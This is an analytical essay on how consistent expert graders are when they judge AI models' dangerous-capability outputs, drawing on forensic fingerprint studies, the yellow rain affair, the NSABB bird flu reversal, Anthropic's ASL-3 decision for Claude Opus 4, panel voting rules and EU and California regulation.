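ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = D + S − C − Tₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a grader gives score k. D is the danger of the output, S is the grader's severity, C is how hard it is to score highly on the criterion, and Tₖ is how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to k. Educational models subtract severity because severe examiners give low marks, whereas a severe grader of danger gives high scores. Papers differ on what "severe" means. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the method to hate speech, "severe" raters label fewer comments hateful.

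The estimates are in logits, the natural logarithm of odds. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, a study of tests for managers, found that five raters' severity ranged over 0.68 logits. Switching from the strictest rater to the most lenient would roughly double a candidate's odds of getting the higher of two neighboring scores, raising an even chance to 66 percent.

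To detect drift, an analyst estimates the same grader's severity separately for March and September. Some outputs must appear in both periods, or the analyst can't tell whether the grader became stricter or the batch was more dangerous. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* extends the method to severity that changes over time.

The basic model also assumes that all graders are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. A single severity figure cannot describe a judge that has become stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work. Zhang and Yang tried to correct new judges' scores with one overall adjustment, which fixed the average but removed less than 8 percent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed.

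### When the new verdict is right

Anchors become less useful over time because human graders come to recognize them, and a model judge may have seen published ones in training. Anchors drawn from short chat answers may not reveal drift in how a panel reads an agent's long record of actions. Labels about uplift go out of date fastest because the public tools they are measured against keep improving. Evaluators can replace some of the anchors at each round and keep the rest to compare results with the previous round. They should record the date of the baseline with every uplift label.

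A label can also have been wrong from the start. Suppose the panel in the invented example learned in June that a step it had thought impractical does work. It would be right to flag the 16 anchors it had passed in March, though the change would still count as drift in the comparison. Other experts could grade those anchors without seeing either verdict, and their reasons would help show whether the panel had learned something or merely become more suspicious. If the new standard is right, the extra flags in September are correct, but the March model was about as dangerous as the September one and its "safe" verdict needs correcting.

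## Expert verdicts that failed to replicate in other fields

Courts and governments have long acted on expert verdicts that were not always repeated by a second expert, or by the same expert months later. Researchers have measured this inconsistency most thoroughly for fingerprints. In the "yellow rain" case of the 1980s, the US government announced a finding before anyone had confirmed it. In 2011 and 2012, a US advisory board changed its advice on two bird flu papers within months, after both the papers and the available information had changed.

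### Fingerprint examiners, tested and retested

A latent print is a fingerprint left by accident, often smudged or incomplete. An examiner compares it with a clean print from a known person and decides that both came from the same finger (an identification), that they did not (an exclusion), or that the comparison is inconclusive. Examiners can also reject a latent print as too poor to compare.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each from a pool of 744 pairs. The researchers knew which 520 pairs matched and which 224 did not, and they chose pairs that would be hard to judge. The FBI paid for the study, and two of the four researchers worked at its laboratory.

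The examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons, or about 0.1 percent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of the matching pairs they compared, and 85 percent of examiners made this error at least once. Yet 65 percent of participants said they were unaware of ever having made such an error since their training, so asking experts about their past mistakes is evidently a poor substitute for testing them.

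About seven months later, 72 of the examiners each judged 25 of their old pairs again, without being told they had seen them before. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that the examiners repeated 89 percent of their identifications and about 90 percent of their exclusions. In a random sample of matching pairs, 29 of 265 correct identifications changed, 20 to "no conclusion" and 9 to false exclusions.

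Examiners had also rated how difficult each comparison was, and these ratings predicted which verdicts would hold up:

| Examiner's rating of the comparison | Same examiner repeats an identification | Another examiner reproduces it | Same examiner repeats an exclusion | Another examiner reproduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious to medium | 92% | 85% | 88% | 77% |
| Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% | 70% | 50% |

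Evaluators of AI outputs could also ask graders to rate the difficulty of each verdict, with little extra effort. "Dangerous" verdicts rated difficult would be good candidates for a second opinion. Some easy verdicts need checking too, since examiners changed about one in ten of the verdicts they had rated easy.

A second examiner would have caught all six false matches, because no two examiners made the same one. False exclusions were harder to catch because some pairs tended to mislead examiners. Ulery and colleagues estimate that another examiner would repeat 19 percent of these errors, more than twice the rate of false exclusions on matching pairs in general. Even so, they estimate that having another examiner check every exclusion blind would cut undetected false exclusions from 8.8 to 1.7 percent of comparisons, while having the same examiner look again months later would cut them to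 2.7 percent.

Comparing how often experts contradict themselves with how often they contradict one another also helps explain why they disagree. On nonmatching pairs, examiners disagreed with their own earlier verdicts about 70 percent as often as they disagreed with one another, so much of the disagreement came from borderline prints that individual examiners also judged inconsistently. If weapons experts repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but still contradicted one another, their disagreement would more likely come from different beliefs about what a novice can do than from borderline outputs.

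The fingerprint error rates do not carry over to AI grading, because the researchers knew whether each pair of prints came from the same finger. Evaluators can build a similar test for whether a model's answer is correct, but they seldom know whether that answer would have helped a particular person make a weapon.

### When the verdict is "inconclusive"

Ulery and colleagues knew whose finger had made each print, but they could not mark an "inconclusive" as right or wrong because they had no objective test of whether a smudged print contained enough detail to decide. The best available substitute was to compare each decision with those of other examiners. On matching pairs, 23 percent of decisions were something other than an identification even though at least one other examiner had correctly identified the same pair.

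An examiner can also avoid errors by rarely committing to an answer. One participant made no false exclusions but identified only 16 percent of the matching pairs. A grader of AI outputs who answered "cannot tell" whenever a plan was hard to judge could make just as few errors and be of little use.

The error rate depends on how researchers count inconclusive decisions. In a study of handwriting, 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly attributed them to the same writer 114 times, a rate of 3.1 percent. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the 3,713 included inconclusive decisions, in effect treating them as correct. Without them the rate is 3.6 percent. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they counted inconclusives as neither errors nor correct answers,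 and had reported several rates, including the one Kukucka preferred.

The choice of how to count undecided cases could matter much more in AI grading. Suppose an expert reads 100 plans, calls 10 dangerous and 60 safe, and cannot decide about 30. The share of dangerous plans is 10 percent if the evaluator counts the undecided plans as safe, 14 percent if the evaluator leaves them out, and 40 percent if the evaluator counts them as dangerous. If a report gives only one of these percentages, readers cannot see that the evaluator made a decision about how much caution to apply.

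Forcing graders to choose between two verdicts would not remove their uncertainty. Most of the fingerprint verdicts that changed moved to or from a middle category, and if examiners had been given only two options, some of those changes might have been outright reversals. A middle verdict can also be informative if graders record which way they lean. In the first fingerprint test, some examiners marked a comparison as inconclusive but noted corresponding features. About 81 percent of those pairs matched, compared with 99.8 percent of the pairs that examiners called a match.

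An inconclusive result gives a prosecutor no identification to present, but it can be enough for an AI developer to add safeguards, as it was when OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability in August 2026.

### What PCAST asked of fingerprint evidence

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods in which an examiner compares patterns by eye. It asked for research showing that each method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and for evidence, including proficiency testing, that the particular expert could apply the method properly. According to Forensic Resources' *PCAST Report*, PCAST found fingerprint comparison to be a valid method, but with a "substantial" false positive rate that was probably higher than many jurors expected.

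The Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* reports PCAST's estimates that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 based on the FBI study and 1 in 18 based on another laboratory's study. The FBI study's observed rate was about 1 in 680, but PCAST's figure is an upper limit that allows for the uncertainty in a count of only six errors. PCAST was much harsher about bite marks, partly because examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

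According to the blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016), the National District Attorneys Association complained before the report was released that PCAST "usurps the constitutional role of the courts". The objection concerns who decides whether a jury hears the evidence, and does not dispute the error counts. The blog also published criticisms of the council's statistics. PCAST (2017) responded to comments from interested parties in an addendum the following January.

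PCAST's distinction between the method and the expert would be useful in weapons evaluations. Developers usually describe their graders' degrees and careers, which are at best indirect evidence of the graders' skill and no evidence that the method works. In the fingerprint study, years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy. A virologist's long career likewise doesn't prove that virologists can reliably estimate a novice's chance of success.

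### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described a yellow substance that fell like rain and was followed by sickness and death. Haig said the United States now had physical evidence, because a laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons made by certain molds.

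In *Yellow Rain*, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) used declassified documents to show that this evidence was a single positive test, done by one laboratory at the University of Minnesota on one sample of leaf and stem. The army analyst who handled the result and her colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish it without further tests, but they agreed to its release after hearing that the news would come out anyway.

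More positives followed from Minnesota and from a laboratory at Rutgers University. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, counts six environmental samples, along with blood, urine or tissue from 20 people. Defense laboratories then looked for the toxins with more stringent precautions against false positives. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, give their results:

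| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Samples with trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental | 0 |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental, 20 from people | 0 |
| Swedish defense research institute | About 50 | 0 |
| French defense research center | Number not given | 0 |

The Harvard biochemist Meselson was a leading critic of the US charge, but Tucker, who presents both sides, also reports that these laboratories found nothing.

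Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down in storage. If so, all four laboratories could have missed them for the same reason, and their agreement would count for much less. A US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappeared from leaf surfaces within a week. But the sample in which Minnesota had reported the most toxin was already seven months old when it arrived there. The US Army and Porton Down each tested a portion of that sample and found none, although they could have detected a small fraction of the amount Minnesota had reported. Meselson and Robinson add that the pure toxins are stable, and that they know of no experiment showing decay under the storage conditions used.

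A 1987 army intelligence report listed positive results for 24 of 146 people who had served as controls, and concluded that the samples could not be used as evidence of toxin weapons. Trichothecenes also occur naturally in the region, and Canadian investigators found them in the blood of 5 of 270 people in Thailand who had not reported any attack. Even a confirmed positive would therefore not have proved an attack. Uplift studies likewise need a group without the model, because people may succeed at a task without its help.

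Under a microscope, the yellow spots consisted mainly of pollen, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. No two spots contained the same mixture, which would be odd for a manufactured weapon. Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, suggested the rival explanation that the spots were bee feces. In 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched a swarm of bees, flying too high to see easily, drop hundreds of thousands of such spots over an acre or more in a few minutes.

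This did not by itself explain the reported deaths, but a joint team from the US State and Defense Departments found that much of the testimony was unreliable too. Earlier interviewers had spoken only to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. When the team questioned some of them again, one man who had described attacks seen "with his own eyes" said he had only heard about them. The team reported in 1985 that its information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. AI evaluators would repeat the interviewers' mistake if they sent a second panel only the outputs the first had flagged, and told the panel so.

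Governments were slow to change their public positions. In June 1982 Britain said it believed chemical weapons, "probably including mycotoxins", had been used. It did not tell Parliament until 1986 that Porton Down had found no trichothecenes. The United States repeated its charge in 1987. It has never withdrawn the charge, according to *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), a summary from ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories. Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, though they could not make a definitive judgment.

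The United Nations' verdict has also been misreported. In the passage Tucker quotes, the UN's experts said in 1982 that they could not call the allegations proven but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence either. ADST writes that the UN found the accusations false. A summary of an AI evaluation could make the same mistake by reporting "we cannot rule it out" as a negative finding.

Unlike the yellow rain samples, a stored AI output does not decay, so a second panel can read exactly what the first one read. But chemists who disagree about a toxin can improve their instruments until one side is clearly wrong, as the defense laboratories largely did. AI evaluators have no instrument that measures whether a page of instructions would be a "significant" help to a stranger.

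### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those with confirmed cases. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether publishing them would be too dangerous. In December the board unanimously advised publishing the main results but leaving out details that could help someone misuse the work.

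At the end of March 2012 the board changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarification.

Since December, both authors had revised their manuscripts after a World Health Organization meeting where participants discussed unpublished data and the authors clarified key points. The board had also received new, unpublished information on how the virus was spreading and evolving in nature, which made the research look more useful for surveillance. Its members heard a classified security briefing and questioned the authors in person. A new federal policy on overseeing such research had come out the day before the board announced its decision. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* quotes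 the board as saying that the additional information "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation".

The reversal therefore doesn't show that the members were inconsistent. Nobody tested that by giving them the original manuscripts again with only the original information. Some of the new information came from the authors, who had an interest in seeing their papers published. But the members did not become more lenient about everything. Even the minority accepted Kawaoka's paper, because the work had used less virulent strains.

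The split over Fouchier's paper is better evidence of unreliability, because all 18 voting members had the same text and briefings. The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. The minority concluded that the altered virus did spread through the air and seemed as pathogenic as its parent strain, so the data were "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that health authorities could make much use of the results soon.

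Two members picked at random from the 18 would have voted the same way 53 percent of the time. A panel of three picked at random would have had a majority against publication about one time in four, and AI developers have relied on panels that small.

In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) announced that the government accepted the board's advice. The statement gives the 12-to-6 vote and lists what the board considered, and the board's report gives the minority's reasons. An AI developer could publish the same information about a divided panel without revealing any dangerous content.

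However, the board's question was broader than the one in a breach finding. The board weighed the danger of publication against the benefits to public health, so two members who agreed about the danger could still have voted differently. Graders deciding whether a model crossed a red line should ignore the model's benefits unless the threshold mentions them.

The board could also ask for changes to the papers. The closest equivalent for an AI system is retraining it or adding safeguards, as Amazon did after the study by Gupta and colleagues. The changed model is a different system, so a better result for it does not contradict the original finding. To check that finding, a second panel would have to grade the original model's outputs.

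## Whether a breach finding can stand when graders disagree

If a second panel graded the outputs behind a breach finding and most of its members concluded that the model did not cross the red line, some people would treat the finding as unproven until someone reproduced it. Others would keep acting on it because the harm could be grave and permanent. One can also argue that graders who disagree about individual outputs can still support a sound conclusion about the system as a whole.

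A hypothetical group of experts helps test these positions. Each expert says "breach" 80 percent of the time if the model crossed the line and 20 percent of the time if it did not, and their errors are independent.

### Findings that nobody can reproduce

A regulator may restrict a model because of a breach finding, and customers may drop it. If a different panel could have reached a different verdict, the regulator and customers are relying on whoever chose the panel. The developer also has few ways to defend itself, because a fresh panel is often the only check. The United States never withdrew its yellow rain charge, even though other laboratories could not confirm it.

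The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable AI models, comes close to this position by requiring evaluations to be reproducible. PCAST asked the same of forensic methods in 2016.

The main objection is that the second panel may be the one that is wrong. If the model did cross the line, a panel of five of the invented experts, deciding by majority, would still miss it 6 percent of the time. A developer that hired ten such panels would have a 45 percent chance of getting at least one favorable verdict, and could publish only that verdict.

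Supporters can answer by requiring developers to register every panel in advance and count all the results. They can also treat a finding that isn't reproduced as unresolved rather than false. These changes deal with the selective reporting, but a regulator still has no guidance on what to do about the model while a finding is unresolved.

### Acting on one credible positive

People who put precaution first begin by considering what happens if a breach finding is true and nobody acts on it. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with margins of safety, and prefer setting "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data.

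*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers one scenario in which AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Even if there were only a 10 percent chance that a model had these abilities, it would add about 1,200 expected deaths a year. These figures are very rough. Righetti's 90 percent range for yearly deaths in this scenario is 1,200 to 305,000.

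A large enough group will nearly always include someone who finds a breach. If a model is safe, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of five hypothetical experts will call it a breach, and an 89 percent chance with ten. A developer who consulted more people would be more likely to face restrictions, which would discourage developers from consulting widely.

Defenders of precaution reply that a positive finding has to be credible. Colleagues can check an expert's claim if it identifies a particular obstacle and explains how the model removes it, but they can't check a bare score of 9 out of 10. Defenders can also limit the response to narrow measures that are easy to reverse. Together, these limits make false alarms less frequent and less harmful, though there would still be far too many to justify punishing anyone.

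### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic took this approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required ASL-2 protections for ordinary models and stricter ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that a model also needed ASL-3 if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below that threshold. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe enough for ASL-2.

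The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50 percent would rule the danger out and one above 80 percent would count toward ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other. The uplift it gave in the weapons acquisition trial was barely within the range Anthropic considered acceptable. Deloitte's testers reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat the experts on far fewer knowledge questions than the 27 Anthropic had set as the threshold.

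Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 saved during training and gave its decision makers all of their scores. This makes false alarms more likely, because the released model may not combine the best results of all the versions. One team wrote up the evidence and another criticized it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then made the decision. They concluded only that they could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and they applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action".

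The new safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related material and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions, and it kept the option to remove or adjust the protections if later tests cleared the model. The company did not have to settle how large the risk was to justify the safeguards. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, it acknowledged that its own staff still debated the question.

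Applying the "cannot rule it out" standard still required judgment. Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released alongside Opus 4, scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, and neither score ruled the danger out. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 anyway, noting that it was below the level that would rule the danger in and that it had done worse than Opus 4 elsewhere. Another company with the same rule and the same scores might have applied the stricter safeguards to both models.

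### Precautions and penalties

How sure a decision maker needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. If F is the harm done by acting wrongly and M is the harm done by wrongly failing to act, acting is worthwhile when the chance of a breach exceeds

F / (F + M)

If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 20 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, safeguards are worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If wrongly punishing a developer is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one off, a penalty is justified only when the chance that the developer is guilty is above 90 percent. People will disagree about these weights, but few would use the same ones for both decisions.

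If later tests show that a model is not dangerous, its developer can remove the safeguards and will have lost only some engineering time and some legitimate uses. A fine can be returned, but that doesn't restore the developer's customers or reputation. Penalties for unproven breaches would also discourage honesty. If Anthropic had risked a fine by admitting that it could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, the next developer would have had a reason to test less or to word its conclusions more confidently.

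Some precautions have serious enough consequences that they need nearly as much evidence as a penalty. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already use, for example, could itself cause harm. For open-weight models, the decision before release has to allow for almost all of the uncertainty, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

### Divided grades, sound findings

Most red lines concern what a system can do or enable, and graders can disagree about many individual outputs while agreeing about the system. Suppose a study collects 300 plans written with a model, 40 percent of them workable, and 300 written without it, 20 percent of them workable. If each grader classifies 80 percent of plans correctly and errs at random, two graders will disagree on about 32 percent of the plans. Each can still expect to call about 44 percent of the plans written with the model workable, and 32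 percent of the others. That gap of 12 points is about three times its standard error, so a second grader would probably find it too. The grading errors made the gap smaller than its true value of 20 points but did not create it.

Righetti's report offers some support for this position. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records made their own estimates of annual deaths in the AI scenario. Their median was 8,000, compared with Righetti's 14,000, and both started from about 2,000 without AI. Righetti calls the medians similar, although everyone was highly uncertain. But the experts and forecasters were commenting on Righetti's analysis, which may have drawn their estimates toward Righetti's.

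Even this level of agreement might not settle whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion and takes that sum as OpenAI's definition of severe harm. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 extra deaths come to about $50 billion. If money were the only test, Righetti's estimate would meet the definition and the reviewers' would fall well short.

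Critics of relying on totals point out that averaging doesn't remove errors that graders share. It also doesn't help when a finding depends on very few outputs. If the red line is the ability to produce even one workable plan, graders who disagree about whether a model's best plan would work also disagree about whether the model crossed the line.

A defender can answer the first criticism by using graders with different training and including some outputs whose correct grades are known. The second criticism has no such remedy, so this argument works much better for a large controlled comparison, like the study by Gupta and colleagues, than for a verdict based on a few striking answers.

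### Choosing a rule for a split panel

Evaluators still need a rule for turning a panel's votes into one verdict. With the invented experts, the choice of rule changes the error rates enormously:

| A panel finds a breach if | Real breaches missed | Safe models wrongly found in breach |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts say so | 67% | 0.03% |
| The lowest of five scores is above the cut-off | 67% | 0.03% |
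| A majority of five say so | 6% | 6% |
| Two experts agree, or an adjudicator sides with the one who says so | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five says so | 0.03% | 67% |

The table treats a score above the cut-off as a vote for "breach". Using the lowest score is therefore the same as requiring a unanimous vote for breach, because the lowest score can be above the cut-off only if all the others are. This rule favors the developer. The biological verdict in Gupta and colleagues' study depended on a version of it, applied to the averages of two panels. The last row gives the error rates if a panel must instead be unanimous to call a model safe.

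Averaging has no fixed error rate, because the average depends on the size of each score. If five experts put the chance of mass casualties at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 24 percent, their average is 6 percent. With a cut-off of 4 percent, the panel would find a breach even though four of its five members gave estimates below the cut-off. When most scores are close to zero, an outlier can only be high, so averaging makes false findings of breach more likely, and when most are close to the top of the scale, it makes missed breaches more likely. Using the median avoids this, but the panel would then also disregard the fifth expert's high estimate if that person had noticed something the others missed.

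With an adjudicator, one person's leanings decide every disputed case, so missed breaches become more likely if that person seldom sees danger and less likely if they often see it. The 10 percent in the table is also based on the assumption that adjudicators are as accurate on disputed cases as on others, which is optimistic because disputed cases tend to be harder.

A bare majority is weak evidence of a breach if breaches are uncommon. Suppose the chance of a breach is 10 percent before any expert votes. A vote of 5 to 0 for breach raises it to 99 percent and a vote of 4 to 1 to 88 percent, but a vote of 3 to 2 raises it only to 31 percent. Under majority rule, the 3 to 2 vote would still lead to a finding of breach, even though a breach probably had not happened.

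Before they see the grades, evaluators should choose the rule according to which error would be worse. They can also set two thresholds for the same votes, a low one for adding safeguards and a high one for declaring a breach. Anthropic's separate thresholds for ruling danger in and out worked similarly.

### When two panels disagree

The 88 percent figure is easiest to derive in odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. A vote for "breach" is four times as likely if there was a breach as if there wasn't (0.8 / 0.2), so each one multiplies the odds by four, and each vote for "no breach" divides them by four. Four votes for and one against therefore multiply the odds by 4³, or 64, which gives odds of 64 to 9, or 88 percent.

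If a second panel then splits 2 to 3, its one extra vote against a breach divides the odds by four. The odds fall to 16 to 9, a 64 percent chance of a breach. A breach is still more likely than not, even though most of the second panel voted against it, because six of the ten experts on both panels voted for it.

That depends on the experts forming their own opinions. If each panel's members copy one another, each panel counts as one vote. The first panel then multiplies the odds by four, the second divides them by four, and the chance returns to 10 percent. Real panels probably fall somewhere between full independence and complete copying.

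The chance also returns to 10 percent if the panels are independent but publish only their majority verdicts, because one verdict of breach and one of no breach are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Knowing the vote counts as well raises the chance to 64 percent.

Different assumptions can change the result just as much:

| Assumption | After the first panel | After both panels |
|---|---|---|
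| As above | 88% | 64% |
| Experts are right 60% of the time | 27% | 20% |
| The starting chance is 1% | 39% | 14% |
| The starting chance is 50% | 98% | 94% |

Evaluators who quoted such a figure for a real weapons finding would have to defend both the starting chance and the experts' error rates. Nobody knows these error rates for whole weapons plans, so the calculation is more useful for showing how much the figure depends on them than for producing a verdict.

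With the costs assumed earlier, a 64 percent chance of a breach would justify safeguards but not a penalty. The starting estimate of 10 percent already justified the safeguards, so the panels were not needed for that decision. People who want safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 5 percent are relying largely on their starting estimate. The votes could still justify removing the safeguards. If the first panel had split 4 to 1 against a breach, the chance would have fallen to about 0.2 percent.

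### Why a second panel may disagree

The explanation may be nothing more than luck. If 60 percent of all qualified experts would say "breach", two panels of five will differ by at least two votes about a third of the time. Splits of 4 to 1 and 2 to 3 therefore need no special explanation, and adding experts would be more useful than arguing over which panel was better. When the gap is too large for chance, the right response depends on the cause:

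| Cause | How to recognize it | Response | When it defeats the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rubric | Panels describe the output alike but define "significant" differently | Clarify the wording and regrade everything | If the red line has no agreed meaning that the evidence satisfies |
| Different evidence | One panel saw records, tests or briefings that the other did not | Give both panels the same material and regrade | If the fuller evidence supports "no breach" |
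| Differing expertise | The split follows the graders' fields | Have people qualified on each point regrade it | If the finding depended on a point its graders could not judge |
| Drift | Graders now score old anchor items differently | Regrade old and new outputs to one standard | If the verdict depended on a standard that graders have good reason to reject |
| Real uncertainty | Qualified graders with the same rubric and evidence still split | Look for an outcome test | If the finding claims that a breach definitely occurred |

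Someone has to decide what a vague red line means before regrading can help, and that should not be a panel defending its own grade. If the people who wrote the line meant "significant" to cover any doubling of a novice's chances, the graders who used that meaning were right. If they never decided what it meant, the first panel's factual observations can stand, but its conclusion that the model crossed the line cannot.

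When panels saw different evidence, regrading should use all the relevant evidence, including any that one panel did not see. Using only the smaller set of evidence would make the comparison between panels fair, but it would produce a worse verdict because it would leave out relevant evidence.

Experts with different training can each be right about their own part of a plan, so evaluators should ask each expert about the obstacles they understand, then combine the answers.

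When grading drifts, outputs need to be regraded before models are compared. Deloitte had updated its rubric by the time of the Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had an uplift of 1.53 under the new version. This allowed a fairer comparison with Opus 4's 2.53 than a score from the old rubric would have.

Real uncertainty is the hardest cause of disagreement to deal with, because grading again will mostly reproduce the split. The evaluator can still report that a breach is possible and estimate how likely it is. That may justify keeping safeguards in place, but it doesn't justify declaring a breach or imposing a penalty. Trials with harmless stand-ins might eventually show which group of graders was closer to the truth.

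### What legal rules require

The EU code gives evaluators more guidance on quality than California's law does, but sets no minimum level of agreement between graders. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the text reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025).

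Companies that sign the code must run evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, methods and conditions, which allows others to check the results or improve on them. A company can demonstrate this through independent reproduction or by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough material, so a second panel is not required. The code lists reporting how far human annotators agree only as an example of how to avoid biased labels. Its rules on evaluations set no maximum error rate.

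The code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, including how accurate similar past assessments were. A company that finds no qualified outside evaluator must also allow for the uncertainty that results. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* combines two of the positions, since it calls for reproducible methods but does not let a company treat an uncertain result as reassurance.

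California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and to summarize their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. The law covers "expert-level assistance" with weapons, but excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form. Graders could disagree about whether assistance is expert-level and whether the public information is similar enough. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

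SB 53 provides for civil penalties and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that reported a clean result while hiding serious disagreement among its graders might violate this rule, although a court would have to decide. A developer that honestly reported results from unreliable graders probably would not violate it.

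US federal courts come closest to asking how often experts are wrong. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told trial judges to check whether scientific testimony rests on a valid method before admitting it. The considerations include whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use. The Court set no maximum error rate, and a judge who admits the evidence isn't declaring it correct.

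Weapons grading would do better on some of these points than on others. Evaluators can supply a rubric, but not an error rate for predictions that a novice would complete a whole plan. A court could still admit such a prediction, because the error rate is only one of several considerations, but its absence would give the developer's lawyer an obvious objection.

It is less clear how courts would treat grades from a model judge. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) describes a draft federal rule that would hold machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert testimony when no expert presents it. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that this would stop parties from avoiding those standards by submitting the output directly. But Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that the committee responsible had decided not to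 advance the draft, which put any such rule more than three years away. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the committee had scheduled a meeting with technical experts for October 15.

### The record others need to test a finding

A second panel can test a breach finding properly only if the first evaluators have kept enough of their work. The record should include:

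- the exact wording of the red line, how the evaluators interpreted it, and the date of the baseline for uplift
- the model version, its settings, and whether its safeguards were on
- all the graded outputs, including those that graders passed, and how the evaluators selected them
- every version of the rubric and the instructions
- the graders' qualifications, their ties to the developer and to one another, and what each of them saw
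- each grader's original scores and reasons, including "cannot tell" verdicts, from before any discussion or adjudication
- the rule for combining the scores, with proof of when the evaluators chose it
- results on outputs with known answers and on repeated outputs
- the results of every panel, including those that disagreed with the finding

The public doesn't need to see all of this. A government institute could hold the dangerous outputs and let a second panel grade them there.

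Existing rules would preserve only part of this record. The EU code requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. If graders flagged one output in 20, five random samples would include no flagged outputs 77 percent of the time. The code also requires any individual records that materially affect how a company understands a risk, which should cover the most alarming ones.

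Companies must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Under SB 53, developers must keep anything they redact from their published documents for five years. If a developer keeps these records but deletes the outputs and original scores, a second panel will have to generate and grade new outputs, and nobody will be able to tell whether a different verdict came from the new graders or the new outputs.
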